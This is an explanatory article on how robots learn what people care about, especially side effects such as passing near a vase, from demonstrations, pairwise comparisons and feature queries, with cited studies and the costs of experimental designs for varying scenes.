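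With more comparisons, success at feeding rose from 5.7% (780 comparisons) to 60.3% (52,326), but success at scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%. The network also had less to learn from than the number of comparisons suggests, because a consistent judge's answers about 324 runs only put those runs in order, which takes about 2,240 bits however many pairs the judge compares. If hardly any run brings the spoon from behind, comparing more pairs of runs won't show that closeness is what matters.

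Tien and colleagues also collected comparisons as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the older runs. The network still predicted preferences well, but the robot still performed badly. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved reaching but not feeding. The misleading input in the feeding task was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward also used.

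The problem persists in language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. It adds pairs in which neither answer is better, and selects those that most reduce the model's reliance on a spurious feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses pairs of answers that differ in only one relevant attribute. A program can make such pairs by rewriting an answer, whereas in the tray example, two paths that differ only in whether they cross the rug are impossible until someone moves the vase.

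### What acting adds

A demonstration is a choice among all the paths open to the person, so it usually rules out more rewards than a comparison of two paths. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* tested the formats in a small grid world with five queries each. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, and comparisons left a larger one.

Acting can also show how much the person minds passing near the vase. Suppose the vase stands on a bare floor and there are three routes past it. The close route incurs the full vase penalty. The middle route takes a little longer, which adds a penalty of 1, but it reduces the vase penalty to a quarter. The wide route avoids the vase completely and has a penalty of 3. The table gives the total penalty of each route for three people.

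| Person | Close route | Middle route | Wide route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind the vase | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Minds it somewhat (penalty 4) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Minds it a lot (penalty 12) | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Each person has a different best route. If the three people are equally likely and β = 3, watching one crossing gives about 1.30 bits about which person it is, while the best single comparison, between the close and wide routes, gives 0.84 bits. At β = 1, the crossing gives 0.54 bits and the comparison gives 0.60, because a less reliable person often takes their second-best route when there are three to choose from. A free choice of route is therefore more informative than the comparison only if the person chooses fairly carefully.

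With a demonstration, the experimenter also doesn't have to think of every response beforehand. Someone who worries about the vase might slow down or lift the tray higher instead of walking round it. A demonstration would record this, but a comparison query between two routes at the same speed and tray height would not.

Finally, a person's answer to a comparison query is a stated opinion, and asking a robot to be careful takes no effort. Someone might prefer the robot's long detour because it looks responsible, even though they would never walk that far themselves. A person who carries the tray round the vase has made an effort to avoid it, so their caution is more credible, although it could still come from habit or a wish to please the experimenter.

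### What comparing adds

Answering a comparison query requires no skill at the task. Someone who cannot hold a tray steady or steer a robot arm can still say which of two paths they prefer.

In a comparison, the person also judges the robot's behaviour directly, whereas a demonstration shows how the person behaves. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite their earlier finding that people think they want self-driving cars to drive as they do, but prefer more defensive ones. A car that learned from their driving would therefore be less careful than they want. With the tray, the robot could instead learn to be too careful. A person with unsteady hands may keep a metre from the vase but be happy for a steady robot to pass at 30 centimetres.

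People can also compare harmful outcomes that nobody would want to demonstrate. A careful person never breaks a vase, so their demonstrations can't show whether breaking one on a carpet is better or worse than breaking one on a hard floor. A robot that can't avoid every accident needs to know this, and it could ask by showing two short animations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also proves that, with unlimited and perfectly accurate answers, comparisons narrow down the reward further than demonstrations do, because they can rank two bad paths against each other.

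A comparison can show two different rooms. Suppose one clip shows the robot crossing the empty rug, and the other shows it taking an equally long route past the vase on a bare floor. Under V the second clip is worse by 4, and under R the first is worse by 4. The answer gives about 0.87 bits of information, nearly twice as much as a choice of route in the room without the vase. A demonstration can't offer this choice, because the person has to walk through whichever room they are in. But the person may prefer one of the rooms, so the question should make clear that it is about the robot's path.

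These advantages depend on showing the right pair. In a maze with lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so the answers often gave little information about the most important feature. Letting the simulated person stop the robot worked better there, because they usually stopped it just before it entered the lava.

### Asking which feature matters

As *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) observes, a comparison does not reveal why the person made their choice. The paper recommends asking for short explanations and varying the possible causes deliberately. Basu and colleagues had already tried a simple version of the first idea. After each comparison, their robot asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They modelled the answer as:

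P(feature i) ∝ exp(β |wᵢ [φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)]|)

The person is most likely to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. In the original room, under V, the vase contributes 4, the length of the detour 2 and the rug nothing. At β = 1, the person would name the vase 87% of the time, the length 12% and the rug 2%. Under R, the figures for the vase and the rug are swapped. An answer of "the vase" therefore favours V by about 55 to 1. The feature query gives about 0.77 bits on average in this room, where watching and comparing give none.

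Nobody has to move the vase, but the result depends on whether people know their own reasons. If they name features at random, their answers give the learner no information. They may also give the reason that sounds most sensible. The formula would fit such answers well, so the learner would be confident in a wrong conclusion.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving preferences, using seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulation, feature queries helped the robot learn the reward faster, even when the simulated users made mistakes. The researchers then asked ten people with driving experience to answer 20 queries of each kind. In ten new traffic scenes, the participants preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time.

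A small pilot suggested that feature queries also made people's comparisons more consistent. The estimated β was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. This may be because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, so that people could name one. If so, some of the benefit came from varying fewer features at once.

Letting users skip feature queries they were unsure about also helped. In a test with one simulated reward, the learner ended with a probability of about 0.8 on weights close to the true ones when users could skip, and 0.6 when they had to answer. But when the algorithm tried to predict skips and choose its queries accordingly, it performed much worse. The researchers suspected that the prediction interacted badly with their measure of how useful a query is.

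Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also drew conclusions from the features that people didn't mention. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and gives only its colour and shape as reasons, the method assumes that weight doesn't matter. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and keeps the preference the same, which creates a new comparison without asking the person anything more. In their user study, describing features did not significantly increase people's effort. When the method is used to learn about side effects, the risk is that people leave out what they take for granted. Someone who says they chose the detour because of the vase may not think to add that the robot should keep its wet wheels off the rug, and the method would then train the robot to ignore the rug.

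The earlier experiment with red and blue cubes shows how much correct reasons can help. Hwang and colleagues added the sentence "the cube is larger" to each comparison and trained the model to base the preference on the part of its representation that matched the sentence. With images of picking and pushing, this raised accuracy on picking after the colour swap from 16.7% to 70.7%, and with all four tasks from 53.3% to 96.0%. With numerical descriptions, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons produced 78.3% accuracy on picking, compared with 54% for a standard model without reasons. A program supplied every reason, so none was mistaken or incomplete.

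### CRED: designing the scene and the pair

If the scene does the separating, software could search for a good scene and a good pair of paths together. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced CRED for this purpose. It prepares each query as follows:

1. It draws many sets of weights from its current belief about the reward and keeps a few that differ greatly from one another.
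2. In a proposed scene, it finds the best path for each of these sets.
3. It calculates how much information the person's answer would give for every pair of paths, and keeps the best pair.
4. It changes the scene and repeats the calculation, using the results so far to decide which scenes to try next.

The person then compares the best pair from the best scene, and CRED updates its belief. "Counterfactual" here refers to which path would be best if a particular set of weights were the true one. The person only compares paths, so CRED doesn't collect counterfactual demonstrations.

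It would still reach the same kind of scene. If it drew V and R in the original room, the best path would be the detour under both, so the pair would be two identical paths. With the vase removed, the best path would be the short route under V and the detour under R, and the comparison would provide 0.47 bits.

Tests in 2025 compared CRED with two other ways of choosing paths. One picked the most informative pair from a pool of random runs. The other used a robot that followed the average of the current belief but took a random action 25% of the time. Ten simulated users had preferences about terrain on a grid and about routes on a street map. In new grid worlds, paths based on the rewards CRED learned scored an average of 0.7% below the best possible. The shortfall was 4.4% for the random pool and 6.3% for the average-belief robot.

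Neither half of the method achieved much alone. The shortfall on the grid was 4.5% without scene design, and 4.8% with scene design but paths from the average-belief robot. A good scene helps little if both paths reflect the same guess about the person, and in an ordinary scene different guesses often lead to the same path. On the street map, all the methods chose nearly the same actions as a robot with the true reward, so that test gives less evidence of each part's value.

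In the 2026 version, Tung and colleagues simulated landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food along streets. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks. It passed 0.95 after four queries on the landing task and ten on the table task. The average-belief robot levelled off at around 0.6, partly because it never left its original scene.

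In a later test of CRED, 25 people answered six queries per method on the table and delivery tasks. For this study, the random pool included paths from randomly varied scenes. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random pool | Average-belief robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
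| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was more accurate than both alternatives, and every difference was statistically significant except its lead over the random pool on the table task. People also found its pairs easier to judge. But the researchers had told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study therefore shows that six well-chosen comparisons can convey a preference the person already has clearly in mind, but not that they can uncover one the person has never put into words.

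Like most methods that learn from corrections, CRED relies on a list of features. It can change several things about the scene from one query to the next, because its model estimates what each feature contributed. Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to notice that a feature is missing from the list, because a change in the person's choice then has fewer possible causes.

### Choosing the format as well as the scene

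CRED always uses comparison queries. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose among seven kinds of feedback while it learns a penalty for side effects. The person can approve or reject an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. In two other formats, the person rejects or corrects an action and also says how severe the side effect is. The seventh format uses the person's gaze.

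The robot first groups situations by their features, for instance into those with no vase, a vase on a carpet and a vase on a hard floor. It asks about at least one situation from each group, and about more from groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest value of:

ψ(f) / [V(f) C(f)] + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in format f, and C(f) is the time or mental effort the response takes. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received, since t is the number of rounds so far and n(f) is the number of times it has received format f. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

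Although Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the information gain, it measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback after training on it. A small value means that the robot has learned from the feedback, so dividing by V(f) favours formats the robot learns from well. For example, suppose approvals arrive 90% of the time, cost 1 and leave a difference of 0.6, while corrections arrive 60% of the time, cost 3 and leave a difference of 0.1. The first term is 1.5 for approvals and 2.0 for corrections, so the robot would ask for a correction despite the higher cost, unless it had tried approvals much less often.

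The method was tested on four simulated tasks: crossing a city with grass and puddles, reaching a goal among vases, pushing a box past hazards, and guiding a chicken across a road in the Atari game Freeway. It caused about as much harm as the best alternatives, or less. In the city, avoiding damage raised the average cost of the journey from 36.1 to 49.2, close to the 51.4 for a robot that knew the true penalties.

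Of the formats used alone, corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they require constant supervision. Choosing the safer of two actions, which is a small comparison query, was less effective alone but worked better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task but after them in the vase task.

The feedback was simulated, except in Freeway, which used recordings of human players. The method also assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and that the robot already knows ψ and C for each person. Grouping situations by features is a sensible way to make sure the robot asks about different combinations, but it can't supply combinations that never occur. The vase task had no carpet without a vase, so the robot could not learn whether the carpet alone mattered.

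### When each format is the better choice

If nobody can alter the scene, even in a picture, the robot can't learn from either a demonstration or a comparison whether the person is being careful about the vase or the rug. A feature query is then better, provided the person can explain their preference and understands the robot's features.

A counterfactual demonstration requires a scene that the experimenter can alter and a task that the person can do safely and with reasonable control. It is most useful when the experimenter isn't sure how the person will show caution, or suspects that people's opinions differ from their actions. It also suits cases where only a few trials are possible, since one careful run can rule out many alternatives.

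Comparisons work better when the person can't do the task, when the robot's abilities differ greatly from theirs, or when the learner has to rank accidents by severity. They are also easier to collect in large numbers, so they suit a reward with many known features. The pairs have to come from scenes that separate those features, or the answers will have the same confusion that Tien and colleagues found.

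No format is likely to be best for every task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained simulated agents on six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups, generally worked best, but demonstrations worked better in a swimming task. In several environments, agents trained on any of the formats did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

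For side effects, comparisons in edited scenes are often a good place to start because they can cover many features quickly. A person who prefers the robot's detour only when the vase is in the scene can then carry a tray through the real room twice, once with the vase and once without. If they walk straight past the vase, the experimenter should ask whether they want the robot to be more careful than they are before concluding that the vase doesn't matter.

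## The cost of staging varied conditions

Carrying a tray through a room twice, once with the vase and once without, takes a few minutes. Staging the conditions quickly becomes more difficult when several features might explain the person's caution, a feature is hard to change, or the test could hurt somebody.

### What the experimenter pays for

Varying the conditions first requires changing the scene. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that moving objects or adding obstacles needs "little effort and cost", which is fair for a vase or a chair. It also acknowledges that building environments can be labour-intensive. In those cases, the learner picks its next environment from a small set, so that users can build new ones as they go.

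The person's time is usually harder to get than the furniture. They have to do the task in every version of the room, and may have to wait while somebody rearranges it. Each extra run near something fragile also risks breaking it.

Finally, some features can't be changed alone. To make a vase fragile, someone has to replace it with another vase, and a glass vase also differs from a plastic one in weight, shine and price. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an example from chemistry. Two runs of a process use 250 degrees and 1.0% catalyst, and two use 200 degrees and 1.5%. As with the vase on the rug, nobody can tell from the results whether the temperature or the amount of catalyst makes the difference.

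A chemist can set the temperature and the catalyst separately, but swapping a glass vase for a plastic one may also change its weight. The experimenter can separate material from weight by using several pairs of vases, such as heavy glass against light plastic, then light glass against plastic weighted with sand. If the person keeps further from the glass both times, weight is a poor explanation for their caution. The experimenter could instead keep the original vase and tell the person it is unbreakable, but this only works if they believe it.

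### A budget for five features

Suppose the tray room has a vase, a rug, a laptop on a side table, a lit lamp, and lids on the cups. Each feature is either present or absent, changing one takes 10 minutes, and the person gives three one-minute demonstrations in each version of the room.

Five on-off features give 32 versions. The experimenter can order them so that each differs from the one before by a single feature, which takes 31 changes:

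31 × 10 + 32 × 3 = 406 minutes

This plan can reveal interactions among any number of features, but it takes nearly seven hours.

A cheaper plan removes each feature from the original room and restores it before removing the next. That takes five removals and four restorations, for six versions of the room:

9 × 10 + 6 × 3 = 108 minutes

Leaving every removed feature out saves the restorations:

5 × 10 + 6 × 3 = 68 minutes

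Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, trace these two plans to a 1973 classification that calls them "standard" and "strict". They warn that a single such plan cannot detect interactions. The table shows what an experimenter would conclude about three people who all go round at first. In the plan without restoring, the experimenter removes the vase first and the rug second.

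| Person | Restoring each feature | Not restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Minds only the vase | The vase matters | The vase matters |
| Minds a vase only on a rug | Both matter | Only the vase seems to matter |
| Minds either object | Neither seems to matter | Only the rug seems to matter |

If the experimenter doesn't undo each change before making the next, the conclusion about the last two people depends on the order of the changes. Had the rug been changed first, the experimenter would have blamed the rug in the second row and the vase in the third.

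Restoring gives a correct result for the second person, but doesn't show that the objects matter only together. Suppose the detour has a penalty of 2. Someone with separate penalties of 1.5 for the vase and 1.5 for the rug, who always takes the better route, would behave the same way, because the objects outweigh the detour only when both are present. Even testing all 32 rooms would not distinguish these two people. A shorter detour with a penalty of 1 would, because only the person with separate penalties would then go round a vase on a bare floor.

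Restoring the original room also makes it possible to check whether the person's route there changes over the session, which would mean tiredness or habit is affecting them. The room comes back four times, and three more demonstrations each time would add only 12 minutes.

The plans also put the vase at risk to different degrees. In the earlier example, someone who is careful about the vase still takes the short route past it 12% of the time. Using all 32 rooms, the vase is present for 48 demonstrations, with about six close passes. If each feature is put back before the next is removed, the vase is present for 15 demonstrations, with about two close passes. If the vase is removed first and not put back, it is present for only three demonstrations.

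Some features usually take longer to change than others. *Split-Plot Type Designs for Physical Prototype Testing* deals with a prototype with four parts, some harder to swap than others, and adds the number of changes to the criteria for a good plan. In the tray room, the rug might take 30 minutes to change because it lies under furniture, and the other features 5 minutes each. All 32 rooms would then take 276 minutes if the rug changes once, halfway through, but 651 minutes if it changes at every other step. However, if the rug changes only once, the person sees every room with it before any room without it, so growing tiredness could look like an effect of the rug.

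### Finding interactions with fewer rooms

Yu and Joseph describe Morris's 1991 remedy of repeating the one-at-a-time plan from several starting points. If a feature's effect varies a lot between starting points, that feature probably interacts with another. Yu and Joseph study computer models that always give the same output for the same input. A person's behavior also varies by chance, so the experimenter needs enough demonstrations to tell an interaction from noise.

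In the tray room, the experimenter could remove the five features one at a time until the room is empty, then put them back in the same order. If they stop before restoring the last feature, this takes nine changes and ten rooms, or 120 minutes, which is 12 minutes more than the restoring plan. Each feature's effect then appears twice, the second time with every other feature in the opposite state. Someone who minds vases only on rugs stops detouring when the experimenter removes the vase, but doesn't start again when the experimenter puts it back in a room with no rug. The experimenter learns that the vase's effect depends on other features, though not always which ones.

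In *Full Screening*, Bettonvil (2010) argues that another variant of one-at-a-time testing is extremely efficient even when every interaction is possible, provided that no effect is negative. Caution can violate this condition, for example when someone has a penalty of 4 if the vase, the rug or both are present. Adding the vase then raises the penalty by 4 in an empty room but by nothing when the rug is already there, so the interaction is −4.

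Fractional factorial designs use only a balanced part of the full set of combinations, which makes certain effects impossible to tell apart. For five features, a half fraction consists of the 16 rooms with none, two or four features missing. The experimenter can estimate each feature's effect and every interaction between two features, as long as no three features interact. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook from the US standards institute, notes that analysts often leave out three-way interactions for simplicity. But such interactions can occur in caution, for example if someone minds a cup only when it is full, has no lid and is beside a laptop.

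A quarter fraction uses eight rooms. One version lights the lamp only when the vase and rug are both present or both absent, and puts lids on the cups only when the same is true of the vase and laptop. Someone with a penalty of 4 for a vase on a rug would then seem to have penalties of 2 each for the vase, the rug and the lamp, even though they don't care about the lamp. Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs*, a table for a statistics program, grades the 16-room design V and the 8-room design III. At grade III, the effects of single features are mixed up with interactions between two features.

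| Plan | Rooms | Changes | Minutes | What it shows about interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | 31 | 406 | All of them |
| Half fraction | 16 | 30 | 348 | Every pair, if no three features interact |
| Quarter fraction | 8 | 15 | 174 | Mixes pairs up with single features |
| Remove all, then put back | 10 | 9 | 120 | Which features take part in one |
| Remove and restore | 6 | 9 | 108 | None |
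| Remove without restoring | 6 | 5 | 68 | None |

The half fraction halves the number of demonstrations but saves almost no furniture moving. Any two of its 16 rooms differ in at least two features, so staging them takes 30 changes, only one fewer than staging all 32.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about factorial designs. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* calls them economical. It describes a trial of seven components of a depression therapy, which needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one of them. Seven separate trials of about that size would need more than 4,000. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* argues that such designs are often impractical in ecology, because each added treatment multiplies the number of replicates. The tray room is more like the ecology case, because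 somebody has to build every combination.

The full design makes better use of each demonstration. With all 32 rooms, the experimenter compares 48 demonstrations with the vase to 48 without it, while the restoring plan compares only three to three. To match the full design's precision for single features, the restoring plan would need 48 demonstrations in each of its six rooms. That would take 378 minutes, slightly less than the full design's 406, but the person would have to carry the tray 288 times instead of 96.

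Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as features or values are added. *Emotional expression in music* studied how listeners judge music that varied in seven ways, and a full design would have needed 14,400 trials, or 240 hours at a minute each. The researchers used a reduced design that left out the more complicated interactions. Even checking every pair of features becomes laborious, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out for robots. The number of pairs rises from 10 with five features to 45 with ten.

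The experimenter can also choose each condition based on the results so far. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how well robots performed as the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint varied. With a limit of 100 trials, choosing the most informative condition each time typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random choice. That figure leaves out the work of changing the scene, and it comes from tests on robots rather than people. The method should still suit the tray room, because if a person ignores the lamp early on, there is little reason to test it in every combination.

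### Collection strategies for robot demonstrations

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of varying scenes for a different purpose. They wanted a robot that copies demonstrations to cope with combinations it had never seen. They named most of their strategies after the pattern that the chosen combinations make on a grid:

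| Strategy | How the scenes vary |
|---|---|
| Complete | Every combination |
| Random | A new random combination each time |
| Single Factor | Only one feature ever varies |
| Diagonal | All features change at once, each to an unused value |
| L | One feature at a time, always from the same starting scene |
| Stair | One feature at a time, with earlier changes left in place |
| No Variation | The same scene throughout |

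L corresponds to removing a feature and then restoring it, and Stair to removing it without restoring it. Gao and colleagues measured effort as the number of feature changes, so changing three features at once counted as three. They acknowledged that this is an approximation, since some features are harder to change together than separately.

In simulation with five varying features, only Stair improved substantially on Random. The researchers then had a real robot arm put a fork in a container. Fork type, fork position, container, table height and table texture each had four values, which makes 1,024 combinations. Stair and L each used 16 of them, with ten human demonstrations per combination. In two new kitchens, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts after Stair, 24 after L and 1 after No Variation.

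Those robots had also learned from a large existing dataset. Without it, Stair's score fell to 0 and L's to 11. Robots without the dataset also succeeded less often with unfamiliar objects on the counter after Stair or L (9 of 15 attempts each) than after No Variation (15 of 15). Gao and colleagues suspected that varying some features had introduced new spurious correlations with others. An experimenter who rearranges a room in a fixed order runs the same risk.

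The robot did poorly on new combinations of some features. With L, it succeeded in 8 of 9 new combinations of fork type and table height, but only 2 of 9 of fork position and table height, perhaps because position and height both change how the arm has to grasp. The researchers suggested covering such pairs more thoroughly. An experimenter studying caution could similarly save the full four-room test for pairs that plausibly interact, such as an open cup and a laptop. Gao and colleagues left camera position out of their main tests because they found it hard to vary in a controlled way.

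Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, built on this work with a strategy called V, which collects extra demonstrations that vary the features a robot tends to overlook. To find those features, they trained robots on data in which two features always went together, then tested them with the features separated. For example, they asked for "the blue cup" when the scene held only a blue star and a red cup. Across six robot models, colour usually had the most influence, while size and the verb in the instruction tended to have the least.

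Every strategy compared used the same number of feature changes and demonstrations, so extra effort cannot explain V's results. With 12 changes and 100 demonstrations of putting a bun in a steamer, a real robot succeeded in 54.2% of attempts with V, 37.5% with Random and 22.9% with L. Each figure comes from 48 attempts, so V's lead over Random on this task alone could be chance, but V also led on two other tasks and with 200 demonstrations. In one simulated test, with verb and size, Random did better than V (68% against 51%).

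Both papers measure how well a policy generalises, not what a person cares about, and the two aims can require different scenes. Diagonal covers every value with the fewest changes, but it changes every feature at once, so an experimenter could not tell which change had made a person less careful. Qi and colleagues' ranking could still help the experimenter choose tests. If a reward learner also tends to rely on colour, the experimenter should check early whether it has attributed the person's caution to the colour of the rug.

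### Hazards too dangerous to stage

Scenes are much harder to vary safely when the hazard involves people, fire or traffic. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example, but it varies the car, the location and the time of day, not whether a child runs into the road. Moving the child takes no more effort than moving a chair, but someone could be hurt in the demonstration that follows. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious injury, the 96 demonstrations in the full plan would have about a 1% chance of causing one.

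Taking a hazard away is often safer than adding one. If a person already cooks beside a lit stove every day, recordings of ordinary evenings show how they behave near the flame, so the experimenter only has to stage the evening with the stove off. This doesn't work for rare events, such as a fire in the living room, because there may be no recordings of the person near one. It also doesn't work for hazards the experimenter can't remove, such as the traffic on a busy street.

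A milder hazard can sometimes stand in for a serious one, such as cold water for boiling water. The person's route round a cup of cold water might show that they want to avoid spills, but it is weak evidence of how much more they would avoid a scald. Props remove the danger, but they raise the doubts discussed earlier about what the person believes.

### Simulation

Software can change a feature almost instantly. If changes take no time, all 32 rooms take only the 96 minutes of demonstrations, and the half fraction takes 48. Fractional designs are therefore much more useful with simulators, edited images or extended reality than with real furniture.

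A simulation still provides evidence about a person's choices as long as the person does the task, but that evidence is somewhat less accurate. In the driving and road-crossing studies, simulators reproduced the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. People also don't feel the weight of a simulated tray.

Some systems replace the person too. *DREAM* (2026) scans a real scene for a minute and rebuilds it in a simulator. A planning program then performs the task 50 times, and the software produces hundreds of variations. The 50 runs took 25.8 minutes for putting a block in a bowl and 84.6 minutes for packing fruit. About a third of the variations passed the quality checks. On the fruit task, one robot model succeeded in 86.7% of attempts after training on the generated runs, compared with 80.0% after training on 100 runs by a human operator. For another model, the rates were 6.7%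 and 26.7%.

Runs generated by a planner can teach a robot how to pack fruit, but they contain no human behaviour, so they can't show what a person is careful about. If the planner keeps away from a vase, that is because a programmer programmed it to.

### Naming the relevant features

A person could also skip the staging and say "stay away from the vase". In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues used such instructions to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. The robot carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers described each situation. A language model read the instruction and marked which of the numbers were relevant. The learner then minimised:

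loss = L + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |R(s with j altered) − R(s)|

L is small when the reward explains the demonstrations well. The mark mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and λ sets how much the marks count. The sum is large when altering an irrelevant number changes the reward, which discourages the learner from using that number. Deleting the numbers marked 0 worked poorly when the language model made mistakes, because the learner could not recover relevant numbers that had been deleted.

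In simulation, a learner given the same instructions without the marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Masked IRL also predicted which of two paths a person would prefer up to 15% better than earlier methods. For a test with a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. When the robot chose paths using the reward learned with the marks, its loss relative to the best path was 44.8% lower than without them.

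With clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. For learning caution, marking an irrelevant number is safer than missing a relevant one, since a robot that ignores a vase may break it. With vague instructions such as "stay away", 47% of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and the model missed 9% of the relevant ones.

A second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to clarify vague instructions, and it identified the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The share of irrelevant marks fell to 30%, but the share of relevant numbers it missed did not improve (12%). This comparison also can't show whether "stay away" refers to the vase or the rug if the two were together in every demonstration.

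Using language saves a lot of work, but the experimenter loses the independent check that behaviour provides. The experts in the study demonstrated preferences the researchers had chosen, so none of them had to work out what they cared about. Someone at home may not realise that the vase worries them only when it stands on the rug.

The two methods work well together. Suppose the person names the vase and the rug. The experimenter first removes the laptop, the lamp and the lids together. If the person becomes more or less careful, their explanation left something out. If they still go round, that is weak evidence that the explanation was complete, and the experimenter can test the four combinations of vase and rug in the simpler room. The whole procedure takes six changes and five rooms, or 75 minutes, and shows whether the vase and the rug interact.
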